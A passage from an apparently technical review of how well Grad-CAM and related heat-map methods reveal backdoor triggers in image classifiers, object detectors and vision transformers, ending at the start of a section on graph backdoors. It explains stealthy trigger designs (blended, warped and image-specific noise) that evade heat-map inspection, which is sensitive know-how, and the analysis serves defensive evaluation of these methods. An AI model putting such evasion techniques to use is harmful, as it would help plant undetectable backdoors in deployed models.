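How much does this matter? Quite a lot, to judge by Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*. They repeated the test on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs with ResNet-18, using two trigger patterns, each either in a corner or at random positions. They scored the same seven methods twice, first with the original procedure and then with one that changed three things:

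- It took absolute values of the gradients for every method. The original did so only for some.
- It selected a fixed number of pixels, the highest-scoring ones, equal to the number in the trigger. The original kept every pixel above a threshold, which could be a few pixels in one image and a great many in another.
- It computed the overlap from those pixels directly, without drawing a rectangle.

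Ya and colleagues say the second change had the largest effect. The table shows average ranks, where 1 is best and 7 is worst.

| Method | CIFAR-10, original → revised | Road signs, original → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 5.25 → 4.75 | 2.75 → 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 → 4.75 | 3.75 → 4.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 → 7.00 | 6.50 → 7.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 → 4.50 | 3.75 → 5.00 |
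| Occlusion | 1.50 → 2.00 | 2.50 → 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 → 3.00 | 2.25 → 2.75 |
| LIME | 6.25 → 1.00 | 6.50 → 1.25 |

LIME went from joint last to first without any change to the models or to LIME. In the simplest case, where the trigger was a white square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph, LIME's overlap with the trigger rose from 0.002 to 0.979. The ranking therefore reflects the scoring as much as the methods, and the 2020 scores are best read with that in mind.

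Grad-CAM came last, or tied for last, under both procedures. Its revised overlap was at most 0.012, so it almost never put its highest values on the trigger. But the revised procedure especially penalizes coarse maps. The white square was only 3 × 3 pixels, so Grad-CAM got credit only if its nine brightest pixels fell on those nine. A smooth blob can cover a trigger completely but peak a few pixels away, and a person looking at the map might well find the trigger anyway. The result is therefore strong evidence against using Grad-CAM to outline the trigger, but much weaker evidence against using it to find the trigger's rough location.

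### Is the planted trigger the right answer?

The test assumes that the model relies on the attacker's entire trigger and nothing else. Ya and colleagues checked this by running 1,000 searches on each of their backdoored models for other patterns that would produce the target label. Many of the patterns they found were far from the original trigger and worked better. A map can therefore score badly even when it correctly shows what the model has learned.

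When they used some of these substitute patterns as triggers, the ranking changed again. LIME's average rank fell to 2.00 on CIFAR-10 and 3.00 on road signs, while Grad-CAM's was 6.00 and 7.00, respectively.

They addressed this by training the backdoor more narrowly. In each round of training, a program searches for a substitute trigger that works well but differs from the original, and the model then learns to give the true label when that substitute is present. On CIFAR-10, the share of working substitutes that overlapped substantially with the original trigger rose from 42% for an ordinary backdoored model to 100% after the narrower training. The narrower training also lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 78.3%. This matters little for a model built only to test heat maps, but it makes the model less like one that anyone would use.

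On these narrower backdoors, LIME ranked first and occlusion second on both image datasets. Grad-CAM ranked last on CIFAR-10 and tied for last with Guided Grad-CAM on road signs. These results weaken the argument that Grad-CAM did poorly because it was faithfully marking some other pattern the model had learned.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) raises a related objection, that the 2020 test did not ensure that the trigger alone changed the prediction. If some of the evidence for "tench" came from the hay in a photograph, a map that highlighted the hay would be partly right. The benchmark, called BackX, sets four conditions for a fair test. The test must not change the model's behaviour, the test images must resemble those the model trained on, the right answer must be verifiable, and the score must change when a map gets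 better or worse. Retraining breaks the first condition, and blacking out pixels breaks the second.

BackX compared nine methods on three image datasets. The triggers were either a picture blended faintly into the whole image or a nearly invisible pattern that differs from one image to the next. CAM methods generally ranked below methods that use pixel gradients, either directly or summed over a series of images. BackX plots its scores as curves rather than giving one number per method, so the ranks that Ya and colleagues report are the clearest numbers for Grad-CAM.

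The two groups disagree about which triggers make a sensible test. Ya and colleagues reject triggers that cover the whole image because, they argue, nobody wants a heat map that highlights everything. They are right that overlap is meaningless for such triggers, but excluding them limits the test to the backdoors that heat maps suit best. Even so, Grad-CAM does poorly in both groups' tests.

Researchers still score maps against known triggers in newer kinds of model. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) studies models that list the objects in a picture and the relations between them. It measures how much of the model's attention falls inside the trigger, using attention maps, which record how much weight a transformer gives to each part of the image. Across 1,000 images, this share was 0.17% in a clean version of one model and 7.7% in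 a backdoored version, so more than nine tenths of the backdoored model's attention still fell outside the trigger. In a second model, the last layer alone would not have revealed the backdoor, because the share there fell slightly, from 0.63% to 0.57%. In the layer before it, the share rose from 0.44% to 15.3%.

### A baseline that ignores the model

An overlap of 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing what a trivial method would score. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 methods, including Guided Grad-CAM but not plain Grad-CAM, with a simple edge detector. An edge detector uses only the image, so its output is the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, and it can't explain what the model does.

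The triggers were small pictures, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, 64 pixels wide and pasted at random positions. Casper and colleagues blurred the borders so that the models would not just learn to detect sharp edges. For each of 100 images, they computed the correlation between the heat map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. The correlation uses all the values in the map and requires no threshold or rectangle.

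Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Five other methods, including plain backpropagation, feature ablation and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Guided Grad-CAM was not among them, even though it had the best average overlap in the 2020 test.

Occlusion showed the opposite change. Lin and colleagues measured an overlap of only 0.11 for 60-pixel triggers at random positions on ResNet-50, one of the worst scores in their study. Casper and colleagues also placed triggers of about that size at random positions, and one of the two networks was the same. The difference presumably comes from the scoring, or from the size and step of the sliding patch, which the user has to choose. Lin and colleagues used default settings throughout and note that other settings might have worked better.

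### When nobody knows the trigger

All these tests apply heat maps to images that contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that no method of this kind can reveal a trigger that is missing from the available data, so they also tested tools that need no triggered images. These tools generate or select pictures that push the model towards a chosen label. The aim is for these pictures to resemble the trigger.

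The researchers planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50. Four were triggered by pasted pictures, four by a change in the style of the whole image, such as a jaguar-skin texture, and four by ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork. They showed the tools' output to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

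People averaged no more than 50% with any of the nine tools. Showing the output of all nine together worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No tool helped much with the style triggers. The survey did not include heat maps, so it doesn't measure how often Grad-CAM would lead a person to a trigger they did not already know.

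## Why can Grad-CAM highlight regions the model does not use?

Grad-CAM's low scores against known triggers are partly due to its coarse grid and the strict scoring. A more basic problem is that it gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient over all positions, even though later layers may rely on one part of the map and ignore another. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight the ignored part as well.

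### One weight for the whole map

Suppose a layer has one feature map with four cells, and the class score is the sum of the top two:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = 2 + 0 = 2.$$

Raising either top cell by one raises the score by one, and changing the bottom cells does nothing. The gradients and their average are therefore

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1+1+0+0}{4} = 0.5.$$

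Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5:

$$\text{ReLU}(0.5\,A) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The highest value falls on the bottom left cell, which the model never uses. Setting that cell to zero would leave the score at 2. If the 3 were a response to a sticker, the heat map would highlight the sticker even though it did not affect the label.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed skipping the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

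$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\right).$$

In the example this gives

$$\text{ReLU}(G \odot A) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which puts the whole score on the one cell that produced it. Draelos and Carin prove that this works at the last convolutional layer of any network with only one fully connected layer after it. The score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. Before ReLU, each cell of the map is exactly that cell's contribution to the score. With several fully connected layers, neither method has such a guarantee.

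Many networks don't have this problem at the last convolutional layer. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each feature map just before their single fully connected layer, so every position in a map has the same gradient and Grad-CAM gives the same picture as HiResCAM. VGG-16 and AlexNet don't average their maps this way, which may be part of why Grad-CAM located triggers less well on them in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

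Maps from earlier layers don't have this protection, including the middle-layer X-ray maps that located a trigger well. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, got different maps from the two methods even at the last convolutional layer of EfficientNet, probably because they took the activations before the layer's nonlinear function.

They also prove a general result about averaging. The gradients can be arranged in a table with one row per position and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, as if the gradient were the same at every position. A better approximation makes every column a multiple of one shared spatial pattern, chosen to fit the gradients as closely as possible. Grad-CAM's error is never smaller than the error of this approximation, and the two are equal only if a flat pattern fits as well as any other.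 In the example, Grad-CAM's error is 1 and the better approximation's is 0.

Better weights only partly solve the problem. On brain scans, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 19.9% of images and HiResCAM's in 25.4%. For pituitary tumours, which on average covered slightly less than one cell of the grid, the figures were 1.3% and 5.7%. A miss is not always an error, because the model may use tissue outside the tumour. A small trigger would presumably be hard to locate too.

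People are unlikely to notice the flaw by looking at the maps. Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet so that HiResCAM was exact and Grad-CAM was not, then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object. For "sofa", 80% of answers picked Grad-CAM's map as more focused and 13% picked HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the objects slightly better (31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM).

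### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed how large the error can be, beginning with a theorem about a simple network. The network has one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and one linear layer that produces the class score. The weights applied to the lower half of the pooled feature maps are zero, so the lower half of the image has essentially no influence on the score. All the other weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, as they might be before training.

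If the network has more than 20 filters, the theorem gives a positive lower bound on the expected Grad-CAM value at every position where the image is not completely black. The bound rises with the brightness of the patch and applies equally to the lower and upper halves. This is because each feature map's weight is an average of random numbers, so the weighted sum at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, which makes the average positive.

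The number 20 comes from an inequality in the proof, and nothing special happens to the network at that value. A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes an average over untrained networks. The map for any one of them could leave a given position unhighlighted, and training might remove the effect.

To check this, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. They fixed at zero all the weights applied to the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. Each activation depends on a wide region of the image, so the top five rows still depend on some pixels further down, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

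They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. For STACK-MIX they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on another, which look more natural. They scored each heat map Λ by

$$\mu(\Lambda) = 100 \times \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{unseen}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2},$$

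where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared values. The score is not a share of the area. A completely uniform map would score 49, and a score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the sum of squares lies in the unseen part.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average positive gradient, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
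| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active positions more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the feature map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights whose map, used as a mask, gives the highest score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
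| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at every position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also highlight the unseen animal. They don't use gradients, but like Grad-CAM, they give each feature map a single weight. This is good evidence that the single weight causes the problem, not the gradients.

HiResCAM can miss pixels the model does use. Its map here is blank over the bottom 61% of the image because the gradient is zero in nine of the feature map's 14 rows. Many pixels in that area can still affect the output through the rows above, so a trigger among them could change the label without being highlighted. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells in the feature map, and a cell can respond to pixels outside the square that the enlarged heat map assigns to it.

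The experiment shows that Grad-CAM can highlight regions a network does not use, even after the network has been trained to work reasonably well. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because few ordinary networks ignore a quarter of the image.

### What the sanity checks rule out

Grad-CAM passed two well-known tests of whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

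Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the weights became random, so their maps can't show much about what the network learned. The maps looked rather like the output of an edge detector. A pasted square has sharp edges, which may be why Guided Grad-CAM did well in the tests by Lin and colleagues but not in those by Casper and colleagues, where the triggers had blurred borders.

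Grad-CAM passed more clearly on some measures than on others. On an ImageNet network, its maps scored near the top of the scale on one similarity measure, close to those of the two guided methods.

Even a clear pass on the first test would be weak evidence that Grad-CAM highlights what the model uses, because passing is only a necessary condition, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. In the four-cell example, replacing the two weights of 1 with random values, say −1 and 0.5, changes the average gradient to −0.125 and makes the Grad-CAM map blank. Grad-CAM passes because its map depends on the weights, yet the original map peaked on a cell that the model never uses.

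Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. Maps of pure random noise do extremely well on it, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. And a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same, because randomising the last layers leaves the earlier feature maps untouched, and strongly active regions will probably still contribute most to the output. Guided backpropagation did badly on the test but clearly beat several gradient methods when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the model's output. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank methods that pass.

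### Similar maps for different classes

The sanity checks compare different models, but for backdoors it matters just as much whether the map changes with the class, because comparing the maps for the true and target labels is supposed to show whether a highlight is specific to the target.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this on correctly classified images from a sample of 1,000 for each network. For each image, they drew one map for the model's top-ranked label and one for its second-ranked label, then measured what fraction of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%, a lenient standard given that two random selections would overlap by about 5%.

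| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The five older methods passed in only 10 of 20 cases. Grad-CAM's one pass was on DenseNet, using the last convolution. When Williamson and colleagues used the normalisation layer just before the classifier instead, Grad-CAM failed there too.

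It is an overstatement to call many of these maps nearly identical based on this test, since two maps that share half their brightest pixels may still differ a good deal. Some overlap is also legitimate, because a model's first two choices are often similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and the same dog is evidence for both. But part of the overlap comes from Grad-CAM itself, which builds every class's map from the same feature maps and changes only their weights. A region that is very active in many feature maps can therefore dominate the map for any class.

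These tests included no backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the object and the trigger usually sit in different parts of the image, so the two maps may differ more than they did here. Still, if both maps highlight the sticker, this is weak evidence that the sticker supports both labels. Clearly different maps, like those Xu and colleagues found in their backdoored AlexNet, are more informative.

CASE is also the name of the remedy that Williamson and colleagues propose. It takes the gradient g for the class of interest and the average gradient h for the three classes that the model most often confuses with it, and removes the part of g that points along h:

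$$g_{\perp} = g - \frac{\langle g, h\rangle}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h.$$

CASE finds those three classes by counting the model's mistakes on a validation set. If the set is clean, the counts won't include mistakes caused by the backdoor, so the true label of a triggered image may not be among the three. Anyone using CASE to study a trigger would do better to choose the true label by hand.

CASE's more distinct maps did not mark more important pixels than Grad-CAM's. Removing the pixels in the brightest 5% of each map lowered the predicted label's probability by an average of 12 to 21 percentage points with CASE and 11 to 19 with Grad-CAM. The difference was not significant on any of the four networks.

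### Testing a highlighted trigger

A hot spot on a trigger therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the trigger caused the label. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a case close to a backdoor, in which a model learned to rely on a white square in the corner of its training images. When the square was present, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in that corner every time. On clean images, which had no square, it still fell there 92% of the time. The textbook presents this as a sign that the model is fixed on that spot, and as a point in Grad-CAM's favour. That may be right, but the result also means that a bright corner doesn't show that a trigger is present, let alone that it changed the label.

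Changing the highlighted pixels and running the model again shows whether the model uses them. In the four-cell example, setting the bottom left cell to zero leaves the score at 2, while setting the top left cell to zero lowers it to 0. These two runs show that the heat map ranked the two cells in the wrong order.

*Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) applies this to a network that searches radio data for signs of alien technology. The study adds an artificial signal to a recording and subtracts the clean recording's heat map from the altered one's, which leaves only what the signal changed. It then erases the regions with the highest values and scores the recording again. The criterion, fixed in advance, was that erasing three regions had to remove at least half of the signal's effect on the score in at least nine of 12 samples. A researcher could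 do the same with a trigger, and fixing the criterion beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

Such tests need a control, because altering any part of an image can disturb a model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested networks that look for defects in industrial products, and found that deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowered the model's score about as much as deleting them at random. The average score during deletion, where lower is better, was 0.486 against 0.498 for random order on a ResNet, and 0.544 against 0.508 on a DenseNet. In these networks, Grad-CAM's use of a single weight per channel should do no harm at the last layer, so there is reason to test a plausible map even when that flaw is absent.

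Deletion tests can also mislead. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that scored better than real methods on some standard tests. An experimenter who planted the trigger can restore the original pixels instead of deleting them.

If restoring the highlighted region brings back the true label, and restoring a region of the same size elsewhere does not, something in the highlighted region was necessary for the wrong label. If the label stays wrong after the highlighted region is restored, the map may have missed all of the trigger or only part of it. Restoring a slightly larger region can help tell these cases apart.

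## Which backdoors do heat maps fail to show?

A heat map shows a location, which is most of what a reader needs when the trigger is a sticker, because anyone can see the sticker at the highlighted spot. But some triggers have no particular location. For these, even a map free of the errors that Grad-CAM can make on any network gives the reader very little information.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, explain that defences such as SentiNet assume a compact trigger that is big enough to show up in the map. These defences also assume that the trigger is the same in every image, since otherwise pasting it onto other images would not reveal the backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) identifies a related assumption, that a backdoored model always "focuses" on the trigger. These assumptions held for the flowers, Post-it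 notes and tattoos used to test SentiNet and Februus. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) accordingly rates both methods well for accuracy and speed.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

Instead of pasting a sticker onto an image, an attacker can blend a picture faintly into all of it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, describe a well-known version that uses Hello Kitty. Each pixel becomes

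$$x' = (1 - \lambda)\,x + \lambda\,t,$$

where t is the trigger picture and λ is a small number, say 0.1. A pixel of brightness 200 under a trigger pixel of brightness 50 then becomes 185. This is the formula for pasting a sticker, except that the mask is 0.1 everywhere instead of 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere.

The earlier example with two feature maps shows what this does to Grad-CAM. There the target label scored 3.5 against 2.25 for the true label, and the heat map highlighted only the trigger's cell. Suppose the second feature map responds to a blended picture instead, equally strongly in all four cells:

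$$A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1.25 \\ 1.25 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its mean is still 1.25, so the target label still scores 3.5 and the attack still works. The heat map for the target label is now

$$\text{ReLU}\left(-0.25\,A^1 + 1\,A^2\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.75 \\ 1.25 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The four values add up to 3.5, so the map divides the score correctly among the cells. But the reader sees only a broad highlight, strongest over the background, with nothing to suggest Hello Kitty. Restoring the original pixels in any one quarter of the image lowers the target score by the same 1.25, so no quarter stands out as the cause.

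*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a slight warping of the image as the trigger. The warping shifts each part of the picture a little, in the same way every time, so a round sign may end up not quite round. The attack succeeded on 98.8% to 99.9% of warped images across four datasets. When forty people who knew how the trigger worked tried to separate warped road signs from genuine ones, 28% of their answers were wrong, compared with at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

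Warping a patch of plain sky changes almost nothing, so the evidence of warping is mostly where the image has edges, which is often on the object. Suppose the second feature map in the example responds to bent edges:

$$A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The target label scores 3.5 once more, and its heat map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

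for the true label. Both maps highlight the object and nothing else. The target map is correct, since the bent edges really are on the object, but it looks like a map of ordinary recognition.

In *WaNet*, the backdoored models' Grad-CAM maps of warped images for the target label looked like maps from clean models. Nguyen and Tran judged the resemblance by eye, and some of it may come from Grad-CAM itself, which often gives similar maps for different classes.

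The first models trained with the warping attack learned to detect pixel-level traces left by the warping rather than the warping itself, although the attack worked about equally well either way. Researchers found this with a test that searches for the smallest pattern able to push images towards a given label. A heat map probably wouldn't have revealed it, because the traces and the warping occupy the same parts of the image.

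Backdoors of this kind are harder to plant than patches, at least when the attacker controls only some of the data. Abad and colleagues tried warping on pretrained networks with 2% of the training images poisoned, and it succeeded at most 59% of the time, compared with 99% for a patch. They drew Grad-CAM maps only for the patch, and acknowledge that their focus on patches may limit how far their findings generalise.

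### Patterns that differ from image to image

Li and colleagues gave every image its own trigger. They used a neural network to hide a short piece of text in each image as faint noise that depends on the image. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on both photographs and faces.

In a comparison of three triggers, Grad-CAM highlighted a small white square with a cross in it and a nearly transparent version of the same square, but did not pick out the image-specific noise. The result for the nearly transparent square suggests that a faint trigger can still show up if it stays in one place.

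The noise also undermines SentiNet's pasting test. When Li and colleagues added the noise made for one photograph to another, the attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time, and a piece cut out of the noise would hardly do better. With faces, noise made for one image still worked on another 98.1% of the time, so that trigger was barely image-specific in practice, perhaps because faces resemble one another.

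*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes an earlier attack that trained the model to ignore patterns made for other images. The model gave an image with its own pattern the target label more than 99% of the time. When the image had another image's pattern, the model gave it the correct label 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Such a model has to check whether the pattern and the picture belong together, much as a website checks a password against a username. A correct heat map should therefore cover both the pattern and the parts of the picture that the model compares it with. Nguyen and Tran report that Grad-CAM showed no visible trace of their backdoor. Even a map that covered all the right places would not show that the model's output depended on the match between them.

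### Abnormal maps in object detection

Image-wide triggers sometimes disturb the map. Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, planted backdoors in object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. One backdoor made objects disappear from the output, and another made the detector label them "person". In the Grad-CAM test, the trigger for both was a faint pattern over the whole image.

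For the disappearing objects, Shin's map for "background" was unusually active across the entire image. For the mislabelled objects, the map for the target class was unusually strong over every object in the scene. A third backdoor used a faint trigger in the bottom right corner to make the detector report an object that wasn't there. Its map was more active outside the false box than inside it. Shin concludes that Grad-CAM might be able to detect these attacks.

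That may be right, but the evidence is a set of example maps, with no count of how many attacks a defender would catch or how many clean images would raise a false alarm. The final report of the TrojAI programme gives a more pessimistic assessment of heat maps for object detectors. The result also depends on which class is mapped, and few people would ask for a map of "background" unless they already suspected that something was missing. The abnormal maps suggest that something is wrong but don't show what the trigger looks like.

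### A compact patch that Grad-CAM missed

Heat maps can also fail to show an ordinary square patch. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) studied an attack in which the patch never appears in the poisoned training images. Those images look like normal pictures of the target class and have correct labels, but inside the network they produce features similar to those of patched images from another class. The researchers took networks pretrained on ImageNet, retrained only the final layer on data that included the poisoned images, and then pasted the patch onto test images.

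The researchers used Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks and attention-based maps for the transformers. In each layer, a vision transformer computes attention weights, which set how much information each square of the image takes from every other. Following these weights through the layers gives a rough map of which squares contributed to the answer, but the map is the same for every class. GradRollout, the version used in this study, multiplies the weights by the gradient of one class's score, which makes the map specific to that class.

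To test the maps, the researchers put a black square the size of the trigger over the brightest point and ran the model again. The table shows how much the square overlapped the trigger, averaged over ten pairs of classes.

| Network | Type | Overlap | Attack success before → after (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 0.19 | 55.0 → 49.0 | 71.6 → 59.0 |
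| ResNet18 | Convolutional | 0.07 | 41.8 → 42.6 | 66.7 → 55.4 |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 0.04 | 34.8 → 37.2 | 73.9 → 63.5 |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 0.47 | 61.4 → 16.4 | 79.0 → 76.9 |
| PatchConv | Transformer | 0.27 | 38.4 → 14.4 | 80.3 → 76.0 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.66 | 83.9 → 31.0 | 85.3 → 74.2 |

An overlap of 0.47 is fairly good for a trigger 30 pixels wide, since two squares of that size score 0.5 when one is shifted 10 pixels sideways.

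On the convolutional networks, covering the heat map's brightest point with a black square hardly affected the attack, which succeeded slightly more often on two of them. Clean accuracy on the convolutional networks fell by 10 to 13 points, probably because the square covered parts of the object needed for classification. On the transformers, covering the brightest point stopped most of the attacks and often restored the correct label. On ViT-Base, the share of triggered images classified correctly rose from 21.4% to 66%.

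The attack was generally weaker on the convolutional networks, but that doesn't explain the difference. The overlap was almost four times as high on PatchConv as on ResNet18, even though the attack succeeded about as often on both.

Subramanya and colleagues go too far when they blame the convolutional architecture. Their evidence is that Score-CAM and a third method, FullGrad, did no better than Grad-CAM on ResNet18. But Grad-CAM has located patches well on some convolutional networks trained on images containing the patch, including a ResNet-50. Hiding the patch during training, or retraining only the last layer, may matter as much as the architecture. The study also never applied the same explanation method to both types of network, so part of the difference could come from GradRollout.

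The blocking test is also strict, because it counts only the brightest point. In one ResNet50 example, the map highlighted the patch but highlighted the object more strongly, so the black square went in the wrong place.

The good results on transformers may not extend to triggers other than patches, the only kind the study used. *You Are Catching My Attention* (2023) found that vision transformers seem more vulnerable to patches than to blended images. Blocking also works best when the defender knows the trigger's size, although on ViT-Base it helped somewhat at almost every size the researchers tried.

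### What a normal-looking map shows

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports that Grad-CAM maps from one kind of backdoored model are indistinguishable from those of a clean one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that researchers have also fine-tuned models to make their Grad-CAM maps unreliable.

Most people who check a downloaded model have only clean images, and a backdoored model is designed to treat these normally, whatever its trigger looks like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 downloadable models have a backdoor, and that 95% of models of either kind give normal-looking maps on clean images. Then 95 backdoored models and 855 clean ones pass the check. One in ten of the models that pass has a backdoor, the same share as before the check, so passing is no evidence either way.

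A normal heat map is slightly stronger evidence against a backdoor if the test image happens to contain the trigger. It is then some evidence against a visible patch, provided that Grad-CAM usually marks such patches on that type of network, but hardly any against warping or image-specific noise. When the trigger causes a wrong label, that label is a better clue than the map.

A normal-looking map therefore shows only that the method highlighted a plausible region for this image and this class. It is no evidence that the model is free of backdoors. Looking for triggers that have no specific location requires methods that don't depend on location. The difference of means is one such method, but it works only if the trigger is known. Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a way to detect stealthy triggers from the model's weights alone.

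## Why is the approach hard to carry over to graphs?

Averaged activations and Grad-CAM maps both depend on the fixed grid of an image. Graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) with links between them (edges), have no such grid. They represent many kinds of data, such as friendships, citations and chemical bonds. Graph neural networks classify such data, and attackers can plant backdoors in these networks too.

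In *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, Xu, Abad and Picek (2023) set out to explain graph backdoors. They cite the activation plots in *BadNets* and the Grad-CAM maps in *DBA* as successful explanations for images. But they say that a graph, especially a large one, is much more complex to draw than an image, and that visualising a graph network is "a time-consuming or even impossible process". They therefore compared explanation masks, which mark the features that matter most to a prediction.

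### Nodes, features and messages

Each node has a list of numbers called features. In Cora, a standard collection of 2,708 scientific papers, every paper is a node and every citation is an edge. A paper's 1,433 features record which words from a fixed list appear in it. Some networks predict a label for each node, such as a paper's topic, while others predict one label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

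Both kinds work by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the numbers of its neighbours and combines them with its own. Take four nodes in a chain, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and suppose that only node 1 has a certain feature. If each node simply adds its neighbours' values to its own, three layers give:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
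| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Real networks also scale the messages and multiply them by trained weights. In a graph convolutional network, the most common design, the new numbers for node v are

$$z_v^{(k)} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\; z_u^{(k-1)}\, W^{(k)}\right),$$

where u runs over v and its neighbours, d counts a node's links (including one to itself), and W<sup>(k)</sup> holds the weights of layer k. Every node shares these weights, much as every patch of an image shares a filter. A network that labels whole graphs then pools the nodes' final numbers, for example by averaging them, and computes the class scores from the result.

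### Two kinds of trigger

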